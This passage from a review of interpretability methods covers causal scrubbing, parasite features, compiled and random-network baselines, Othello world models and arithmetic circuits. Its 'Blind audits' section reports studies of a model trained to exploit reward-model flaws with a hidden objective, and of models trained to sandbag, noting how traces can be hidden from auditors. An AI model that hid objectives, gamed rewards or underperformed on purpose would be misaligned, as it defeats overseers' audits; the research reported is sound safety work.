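The researcher also replaces the activations of parts that the explanation doesn't mention with their activations on random inputs. Suppose two parts of the network each hold c and the output uses their average, but the explanation mentions only one of them. The interchange test on a+b still gives 12, since both parts keep their base value of 3. Scrubbing exposes the omission by replacing the unmentioned part's activation with its activation on, say, (7, 1, 9), which changes the answer from 6 to 1 + 2 + (3 + 9)/2 = 9.

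Scrubbing is stricter in this respect, but a very detailed explanation can pass it easily. The more distinctions an explanation makes, the fewer inputs it treats as equivalent, and the less scrubbing can replace. If an explanation treats every input as unique, scrubbing changes nothing and the explanation passes perfectly, just as a copy of the network would be perfectly faithful.

### Statistical tests of circuits

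All these scores come from samples. If 100 random swaps all turn out as predicted, the true rate could still be 97%, because at that rate 100 swaps in a row would turn out as predicted about one time in twenty. Researchers who check the score after every batch and stop when it looks good will be misled more often than that. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with "anytime-valid" evaluation, whose statistical guarantee holds no matter when the researcher stops.

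In 2024, Shi and colleagues developed hypothesis tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has any superfluous parts. They tested six circuits from the literature. The circuits built into a model by hand met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

The meaning of a test result depends on what the circuit is compared with. A circuit can easily beat random circuits of the same size, because most random sets of connections can hardly do the task. Given enough prompts, almost any circuit will fail to match the full model exactly, because leaving anything out usually changes the outputs slightly. The size of the gap between the circuit and the full model is therefore more informative than whether the gap is statistically significant. Even when a circuit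 passes, other circuits may pass the same test.

### 45,543 readings of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They used both of the field's main strategies:

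- Starting from circuits, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled the neurons in each one with logic gates, such as AND and OR, in every way that was consistent with the activations. There were 535.8 labellings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.
- Starting from algorithms, they took two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such placements, and both formulas had some.

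Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

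They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search its earlier layers, so 3,209 is a minimum for the whole network only if those layers contain at least one valid circuit.

Some of these rival explanations may disagree less than the counts suggest. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. It is an OR gate with a threshold between 0 and 1, and an AND gate with a threshold between 1 and 2. Both labels are consistent, but each leaves out part of what the neuron computes, and the single label "sum" could replace them. XOR also has only four inputs apart from added noise, so it does little to narrow down the explanations. The second strategy's result is harder to dismiss, because two different formulas passed the interchange test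 perfectly in the same network.

Language models are much larger and do many more tasks, which could raise or lower the number of rival explanations. As Méloux and colleagues say, anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why. It was still present in the networks that combine rearrangements, which one team explained using matrices and another using cosets.

### Any network, any algorithm

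Méloux and colleagues assigned variables to groups of neurons. Distributed alignment search can change coordinates first, which gives it more ways to succeed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the change of coordinates can be any invertible function. They proved that the network then matches every algorithm for the task perfectly, under five assumptions:

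- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every token.

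The three-number network shows roughly why the result holds. Suppose the network computes a+b first, but someone claims that it computes b+c first. An unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Since every input has its own activations, the table can map those for (1, 2, 3) to "b+c = 5, a = 1" and those for (4, 5, 9) to "b+c = 14, a = 4". Swapping the second value of b+c into the first entry gives "b+c = 14, a = 1". The claimed algorithm requires the output 15, so the table maps this new entry to activations from which the network outputs 15, which exist by the third assumption. The network passes the test, but the map did the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

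The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and the task with two names. The algorithm had a single variable for whether the sentence follows the pattern "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". With a flexible non-linear map, IIA reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. The theorem does not cover these models because it assumes that the network solves the task, so the experiment makes the problem look worse than the proof does.

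Not every match succeeded. In another task, the network had to judge whether two pairs of vectors were of the same kind, both equal or both unequal. An algorithm that began by copying the first vector stayed at about 50% with every map they tried. They attribute this to their map being too small, since the vector seems to be present in the activations. Still, a search with a limited map can reject some algorithms.

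### Keeping the map simple

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations, and the same experiments partly support this. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, and even before it began. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task. The linear map's score therefore depended on what the model had learned, unlike the flexible map's.

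Networks appear to store some information non-linearly, so a linear test could miss a real mechanism that uses it. Nobody has a principled rule for how complex the map may be. Researchers debated the same question about probes without resolving it, although they proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise or how long a description it needs.

Even simple maps can find mechanisms that aren't there. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, described how a linear map can join two unrelated directions. Suppose that in a model that adds two-digit numbers, a direction d is +1 when a sum needs a carry and −1 when it doesn't, but the model never uses d to add. Another direction, s, is 0 on ordinary sums. Pushing s well below zero lowers the answer by ten, and pushing it well above zero raises the answer by ten. A linear map can define new coordinates

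u = d and v = s − 2d

On 27+64, which needs a carry, d = 1 and s = 0, so u = 1 and v = −2. On 18+11, which doesn't, u = −1. Copying u from the second sum into the first while keeping v fixed gives d = −1 and s = v + 2d = −4. The answer falls from 91 to 81, as it would if u were the carry. If both sums need a carry, u stays the same and so does the answer. The swaps match the algorithm perfectly, although d normally has no effect on the answer. The researchers call u a parasite feature. The illusion that Makelov and colleagues found is a special case, in which one direction is disconnected from the output and the other is normally dormant.

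To show how easily this happens, the researchers searched a Pythia model for a rule that English doesn't have, in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". They found that a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates made the subject's gender control the verb. The model handles English agreement well, so the mechanism they found almost certainly doesn't exist in it. They also proved that pure rotations can produce parasite features, though under stricter conditions.

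They then applied the method to carrying in Llama-3.1 8B, where rotations had not reliably located the carry variable. The slightly more flexible map did much better. But when they deleted the two dimensions it had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. They could also use the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do. Other parts of the model might have compensated for the deletion, and Llama may well represent the carry elsewhere or in a non-linear form, but the successful swaps are no longer good evidence either way.

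One useful check was to move activations around the two-dimensional plane and record the output at each point. For genuine agreement in number between subject and verb, ordinary inputs already lay in the regions that produce their own outputs. In the parasitic cases, ordinary inputs all lay in a region where the output didn't change, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

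### New inputs and multiple explanations

One could also require an explanation to hold on new inputs. The map in the theorem is an extreme case of overfitting, and it is not guaranteed to be learnable from limited data or to work on unseen examples. But when Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on held-out examples with the same structure as the training examples, the models with random weights still scored 100%. Catching a map that memorises probably requires inputs that differ in kind, such as numbers from a different range or sentences built in a different way.

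A failure on such inputs is also hard to interpret, because the network may use one mechanism on familiar inputs and another elsewhere, in which case the explanation could still be correct within its original scope. New inputs also might not expose a parasite feature. If d tracks carries and s changes answers across a wide range of sums, the false mechanism will generalise as well as d and s do.

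Another response is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different entities but predict the same experimental results, and physicists use both. If the only goal is to predict or control a model's behaviour, any explanation that lets people do so may be good enough.

This works when the explanations have the same implications for everything one might want to do, but rival explanations of a network often don't. For example, two formulas for XOR that put a gate in different neurons may imply that a repair has to change different neurons. Joshi and colleagues suggest stating which hypotheses the evidence so far can't distinguish, a set they call an equivalence class. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.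 A researcher can therefore accept several explanations provisionally and look for an experiment that would distinguish them before relying on any one. That seems a better policy than insisting on a unique explanation from the start or treating all of them as equally true.

### A procedure for testing a claim

**Researchers should decide beforehand what would refute the claim.** The claim should name the inputs, the location, the variable and its effect. For example, it might be that on two-digit sums, a particular direction in layer 20 of Llama-3.1 8B records whether a carry is needed, and the model uses it to set the tens digit. If this is true, swapping the value along that direction between two sums should change the answer by ten if only one of them needs a carry. Deleting the direction should reduce accuracy on sums that need a carry, unless other parts of the model compensate. A researcher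 can write down both predictions, and how large the effects must be, before looking at the test data.

Claims should not go beyond the planned evidence. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model refusing requests. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can say that the intervention works under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks.

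*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tests whether a language model's explanation of its own answer draws on what caused the answer. Eftekharizadeh used separate data for building the methods, settling the remaining choices, and testing, and analysed each test set only once. Eftekharizadeh also chose where to intervene before seeing any intervention's results, because otherwise a researcher can try every layer and report the one that works.

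**A good control removes only the variable being tested.** Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. In one model, a direction in the activations predicted which option the sentence had named, with 95% of the variance explained. Changing the activations along this direction affected the explanation more than changing them along the control, a random direction with matching geometry.

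That would usually count as a success, but Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the labels for which option the sentence had named. This direction produced 61–76% of the same effect. Only the remainder could be specific to the named option, and it was too small to meet the standard set in advance. A fourth model met the standard on one measure, but the interventions being compared had changed its activations by different amounts, which weakens the result.

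The table matches controls to the kinds of evidence in this section. The first three controls come from Eftekharizadeh, and the last two follow from the work on flexible maps and parasite features.

| Evidence | Another possible reason for it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few parts account for most of the effect | They matter for any text | Test parts of the same kind, in the same layer, that are equally important in general |
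| Copying an activation from another run changes the output | Any foreign activation would | Copy from a run with a different value of the variable, and from a neutral run |
| Pushing along a probe's direction changes the output | The direction affects the output whatever it encodes | Fit the direction again with scrambled labels |
| Swaps match the algorithm | The map does the computation | Repeat the search on a network with random weights |
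| Swaps match the algorithm | The map joins unrelated directions | Search for a variable the model shouldn't have, and delete the location |

If a control produces as large an effect as the real intervention, the experiment has not established the proposed mechanism. The model might still use that mechanism in another location or with a different encoding.

Barez and colleagues recommend checking that a finding survives paraphrases, new random seeds and small changes to the method's settings. They also measure specificity, which is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If disabling a part lowers performance by 30 percentage points in addition, 5 in French and 5 in spelling, its specificity for addition is 30/40 = 75%. This figure depends heavily on the choice of controls, and would rise to 100% if French and spelling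 were left out.

According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. They want researchers to report the inputs on which an explanation fails, and to evaluate every method on five dimensions: whether its scores match the measured effects of the model's parts, how much of the behaviour it covers, how stable its findings are, whether the parts it identifies are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether people can use the explanation. Researchers could test the last by comparing how well people predict the model's answers with and without the explanation.

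Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and that measuring all five dimensions takes substantial resources. A smaller study can still report its failures and the rival explanations it hasn't ruled out. A study of the carry in Llama would report that the swaps usually changed the answer as predicted, that deleting the location lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, and that the model may compute the carry somewhere else or not at all.

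## Checking the methods on systems whose workings are known

To measure how often a method produces wrong explanations, researchers need to test it on a system they already understand. Controls can expose a wrong explanation of a language model, but they can't show how often a method errs, because nobody has the right explanations to compare. If a method misses a mechanism that is known to be there, or finds one in a system that has none, there is little reason to trust it on an unknown network. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the known system may be easier to explain than the unknown one.

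### A radio and a games chip

A schoolteacher once advised the biologist Yuri Lazebnik to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Lazebnik imagines his colleagues trying to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. They buy many working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone finds that removing a certain part stops the music, and names it the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then finds a different essential part and shows that the radio can play without the first one. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which part the radio needs, presumably because the parts are aerials for different wavebands. Researchers who ablate attention heads on only one kind of prompt could similarly disagree about which heads are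 essential.

The biologists can repair the radio if a component has visibly burnt out. They probably can't if several components are out of tune, because a mistuned component looks the same as a working one and has the same connections. Lazebnik thinks an engineer would succeed because engineers have a standard, quantitative language for circuits. His essay is satire. Unlike the biologists with the radio, researchers can read all of a network's settings, but they have no equivalent of an engineer's diagram showing which groups of parts form an amplifier.

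In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that, along with a nearly identical version, powered the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run old games in simulation. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

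The researchers knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on other parts, such as the registers that hold numbers and the unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

In the lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game could still draw its first frame. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, another 200 were essential to two games, and 186 were essential to only one. A transistor does something simple, such as forming part of an adder, and a game fails without it only if starting that game depends on that function. Calling some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" would therefore be misleading, and the list of "specific" transistors would probably change with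 a different set of games.

Their other methods also found patterns:

| Method | Apparent finding | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | There are several types | There is only one physical type |
| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five examples have no direct role in setting it |
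| Average the activity in each region | Regions have their own rhythms, much as in a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Use one region's past activity to predict another's | In Pitfall, the accumulator (which holds results) doesn't influence the registers | It does |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they say little about how the chip processes information |

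Most of these measurements were accurate, but inferring a part's function from when it is active or essential would be a mistake. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake when they label a neuron by the text that activates it.

### Better experiments than breaking transistors

Interpretability researchers can reply that their experiments are better. Jonas and Kording could manipulate anything in the simulation, but in their causal experiment they only disabled transistors, and they only watched games start up. They acknowledge that these lesions would have been far more meaningful if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running.

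Activation patching on the chip would mean copying the first register's contents from a run on 4 + 3 into a run on 2 + 3. If the answer changed from 5 to 7, that would be good evidence that the register holds the first number. Breaking one of the register's transistors would show only that the sum went wrong. Researchers can copy any activation in a network from one run to another in the same way.

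This is a good defence of experiments that predict a particular new output. It does little to defend lists of heads that matter or features that activate on certain words, which are closer to the lesions and the brightness curves. Patching also requires some idea of what to look for. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had any. It was harder to guess that the network that adds modulo 113 uses trigonometry.

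### Transformers with a known circuit

In 2023 Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer. One program calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are x. For "axbx" the answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. An attention head then averages these values by attending equally to all positions so far. Because the network is compiled from a known program, researchers know what each part does before they apply any interpretability method.

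Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, their automated circuit search, on two compiled transformers, and with the right settings it recovered both circuits. This is a fairly easy test that a method should pass, because a compiled network contains little besides its circuit and stores its variables separately. It has none of the overlapping features or backup heads that complicate the search in GPT-2.

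InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, is more realistic because its transformers learn their weights by gradient descent. Training also plants a known circuit in each network, by rewarding it when swapping an activation changes the output as the matching swap would in a chosen algorithm, and penalising it when swapping anything outside the circuit affects the output. One of the models has a planted circuit for the task with Mary and John.

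With a planted circuit, researchers can count a method's errors. If the circuit has ten connections and a search returns twelve, eight of them correct, the search has missed two and wrongly included four. A faithfulness score can't distinguish these errors. But planted circuits may make the methods look more accurate than they are on ordinary networks, because the training makes the network behave well under swaps, and many discovery methods rely on swaps or approximations to them. The penalty also discourages the weak side effects that parts of an ordinary network have on one another.

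A circuit that includes only one of two redundant parts can be perfectly faithful, so a researcher who prefers the smallest faithful circuit will choose a wrong one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a tiny network to show how an intervention reveals the missing part. Two internal units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. When the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

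### Readable features without training

The opposite test uses a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each model. One version was the model before its first training step. In the others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, with or without keeping the learned token vectors. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

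The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model explain each feature based on examples of text that activated it. The language model then saw passages with certain words marked and used the explanation to judge whether those words had activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The accuracy with which the autoencoders reconstructed activations also didn't clearly distinguish trained networks from random ones.

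The examples help explain the scores. In one random network, a feature's strongest activations were all on the word "small", and the explanation described adjectives of size. Another feature responded to "tasks", and its explanation referred to responsibilities and professional contexts. These explanations predict the activations quite well but make the features sound more abstract than they are. A random network still produces much the same pattern of activations each time "small" appears, so a feature can detect the word even though the network can't do anything useful with it.

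Simple algebra suggests why an autoencoder finds such patterns. Suppose the activations entering a layer are 2d₁ + 5d₂, a sum of two feature directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

W(2d₁ + 5d₂) = 2(Wd₁) + 5(Wd₂)

The directions have changed, but the result is still a sum of two features with the same strengths, so an autoencoder may be able to recover both features. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers with ReLUs can make inputs look sparser than they were. The researchers don't know which effect matters more in the transformers.

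A different measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature active only on the token "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over four tokens has 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens while still matching their explanations. In random models, entropy tended to stay low.

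The study shows that a high average explanation score is poor evidence that an autoencoder's features come from learned computation. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. The problem may also depend on the model and the data. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smaller Pythia models, and earlier studies found clear differences in one-layer language models and in models trained on chess.

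### Why a dead salmon seemed to respond

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analyses found places in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan tests so many places that some will appear to respond by chance, and the analyses had not corrected for this. At the usual 5% threshold, 600 tests would give about 30 positive results even if there were no real effects.

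*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with a BERT model whose weights are random. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these weak correlations, but it wouldn't fix a second result, that a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. The probe probably succeeded because the random network keeps words such as "awful" and "great" distinguishable, so the probe can learn which of them occur in positive reviews.

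The paper's remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network. If r of B copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + r) / (1 + B)

If three of 100 copies do as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, p is below 0.05 only if none of them does as well.

In a comparison of trained BERT with 100 randomised copies, every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already in the words themselves and the test measures only what the trained network adds.

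How much a network's layers appear to add depends on the baseline they are compared with. In a test on Pythia, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the learned token vectors. The vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in where named places lie on the globe. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the last layer. If the researchers had compared the last layer only with guessing, they would have credited the layers with geographic information that was already in the token vectors.

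Comparing results on a trained network with results on a random one is a weak test of an explanation. Passing it shows that the method would not have reported the same thing on a random network, but several incompatible explanations can pass. Causal tests need this comparison too, because a flexible enough map can match an algorithm to a random network.

### Blind audits

Safety researchers want to know whether these methods can find a problem in a large model when the people using them don't know what it is. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model on documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Then they trained it to exploit some of those flaws. It also began to exploit others that were only described in the documents. One of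 its habits was to add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because according to the documents, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

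This result is encouraging, but it isn't a clean comparison between looking inside a model and testing it from outside, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the data contained documents describing the flaws the model was exploiting. To isolate what the internals contribute, one would need some teams with the weights but not the data, and others with the data but not the weights. The game also used only one model, which had a hidden objective, so it couldn't measure how often teams would raise a false alarm.

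*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later game in which one team prepared five models and trained only some of them to underperform deliberately under certain conditions. The other team could not reliably tell which ones. Probes and other methods that use a model's internals were more promising than studying its answers, but they were vulnerable to other behaviours that the first team had trained into the models. Training an underperforming model on a single correct demonstration restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

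A planted trait resembles a natural one in some respects. The model that exploited reward models had generalised beyond its training examples, as people fear an unintended objective would. But its training data explicitly described the trait. An objective that arose in ordinary training might not be described in any training documents, and might have no feature with an obvious label.

Planting a trait in a model can also leave traces that make the trait easier to find. In 2025 Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared models' activations before and after training on a narrow subject. The differences revealed the subject even when the models were processing unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed these traces, so designers of future audits can do the same to make planted traits harder to find. Those audits would still test auditors on problems that someone had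 thought of in advance.

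## From mechanism to competence: general method or collection of shortcuts

A model that gives the right answer may have worked it out, remembered it, or applied a rule of thumb that happens to work for that question. Its answers are often consistent with all three, so people who disagree about whether a model is intelligent or merely successful sometimes examine its mechanism to decide.

### Block's lookup table

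In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would pass any conversational test that fits within that length, but the only intelligence involved would be that of the people who wrote the conversations. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

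Nobody could build this machine, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Even the small share of meaningful strings would be far too large to store. This suggests an objection to Block. A real model has limited storage, so if it does well on enough new cases, we can already tell from its behaviour that it isn't a table. The network that learned addition modulo 113, for example, correctly answered sums that were not in its training data.

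The objection works against a pure table, but a model can use something between a table and a general method. It could have hundreds of rules of thumb, each right for some inputs, and do well on new cases that resemble those in its training data. For small tasks, even a pure table remains possible. There are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a model with billions of parameters could store them all.

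In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe language models as mixtures of mechanisms that range from Block-style memorisation to compact general procedures. They therefore ask which kind of mechanism handles a given task, rather than whether language models as a class understand.

### A transformer that plays Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

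Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small transformer to continue lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C5". They never gave it the board or the rules, but according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal. It also did well when the researchers withheld from training every game that followed one opening, about a quarter of all possible games, so it wasn't reproducing memorized games.

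Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square from the network's activations. Non-linear probes were wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares, but linear ones did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. The network predicts moves for both players, so it records a disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were almost perfect. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such probes worked even on a one-layer network, so networks may learn a readable board fairly easily.

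The interventions are better evidence that the network uses this board. Both teams edited the activations to flip or erase a disc, and the network then predicted moves that were legal only on the edited board. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this to confirm that the recorded board has a causal role.

Later work found that many local rules do much of the computing. In 2024 Lin and colleagues described rules that update certain squares only when someone plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. They also found neurons that detect when a pattern makes a particular move legal, and "clock neurons" that track the stage of the game and favour moves common late on, such as those at the edge. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* fitted short decision trees to the 2,048 neurons in one layer, and the trees described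 913 of them well. Ablating the neurons for one pattern of discs did five to ten times as much harm to predictions that depended on that pattern as to predictions that depended on other patterns.

### What counts as a world model

These local rules don't necessarily refute the claim that the network has a model of the board. Suppose A1 is black, B1 and C1 are white, and D1 is empty. Black can play D1 because it traps the two white discs. A neuron that detects exactly this pattern implements a local rule that is always right. The whole board has only 1,036 such patterns, counting every square, direction and number of trapped discs. A network with a detector for each one would look like a collection of small rules, but together they would determine the legal moves in every possible position. A clock neuron is less reliable, because edge moves are common late in the game but not always legal.

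The claim that the network has a world model is testable if it means that the network keeps a value for every square, updates it by the rules of the game, and uses it for every prediction that depends on that square. In the example, changing C1 to black or emptying B1 should make D1 illegal along this row. Changing B1 to black should leave D1 legal, because a move there would still trap C1. A network that merely associated D1 with crowded rows would probably get some of these cases wrong.

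By this standard, the Othello network has a world model for much of the game, but probably not all of it. It seems to use the recorded board less in the last few moves, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* found hints of several separate circuits at that stage. With few empty squares left, a simpler rule may be enough. The edits also tested only the next move. They don't show whether an edited board would carry over to later moves, because the network may recompute the board from the list of moves each time.

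### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for a world model in a different way. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted new orbits very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is

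F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

so halving the distance r makes the force four times as strong. The formulas they recovered looked nothing like this, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

A network can predict orbits without computing forces. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and continuing along the ellipse is enough to predict a planet's next position. If the network had been computing the force, it should have learned to output it easily and consistently. Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks by training them further to output the board. When a network output the wrong board, that board often still allowed the same legal moves as the real one, which suggests that the network had kept mainly the information it needed for the next move.

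The orbit result is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without learning a general law. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the test measured what the network readily learned next and didn't locate the parts that predicted the orbits. The result also depends on how the network is built and trained. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on slightly noisy data to predict positions as continuous quantities, and these networks fitted ellipses. When the researchers also limited the network's attention to the immediate past, it developed representations of the Newtonian force instead, presumably because a short stretch of an orbit gives little information about the whole ellipse.

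### How language models add 36 and 59

Two-digit addition is a good case for comparing explanations because several teams have studied it in similar models. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59. One path estimated the sum at about 92, while another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer. When asked how it had added the numbers, Haiku described the method taught in school instead.

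The rule for the last digit also applies in text without an explicit sum. For example, the features for adding a 6 and a 9 were active in a citation whose year one can work out from the journal's volume number and founding year.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that the models represent a number a by its size and its position on four circles:

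a, and cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle forms a helix. To add two numbers, the model turns each circle by the first number and then by the second, as in the "clock" procedure for modular addition. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, the same position as 180, where numbers ending in 5 lie. On the circle with T = 100, the sum is at 342 degrees, the position of 95.

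They replaced the activation for a with the one their formula predicts. At the best layer in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Fitting a helix to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14–18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But they couldn't isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices. This step was also the weakest part of the explanation of modular addition.

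Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that language models use a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic, in which each neuron responds to a simple pattern and slightly raises the scores of the matching answers. One neuron in Llama-3 8B is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, so it helps with 226 − 68 = 158. Others respond when a number is even or falls within some range. Disabling all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the relevant prompts by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy did not fall further because several other heuristics also favour the right answer.

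| Account | Models | Inputs | How much it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36 + 59 as the main example | One answer in detail |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1 8B | Sums of numbers from 0 to 99 | In GPT-J, formulas for the most important neurons give about 75% of the performance of their real values |
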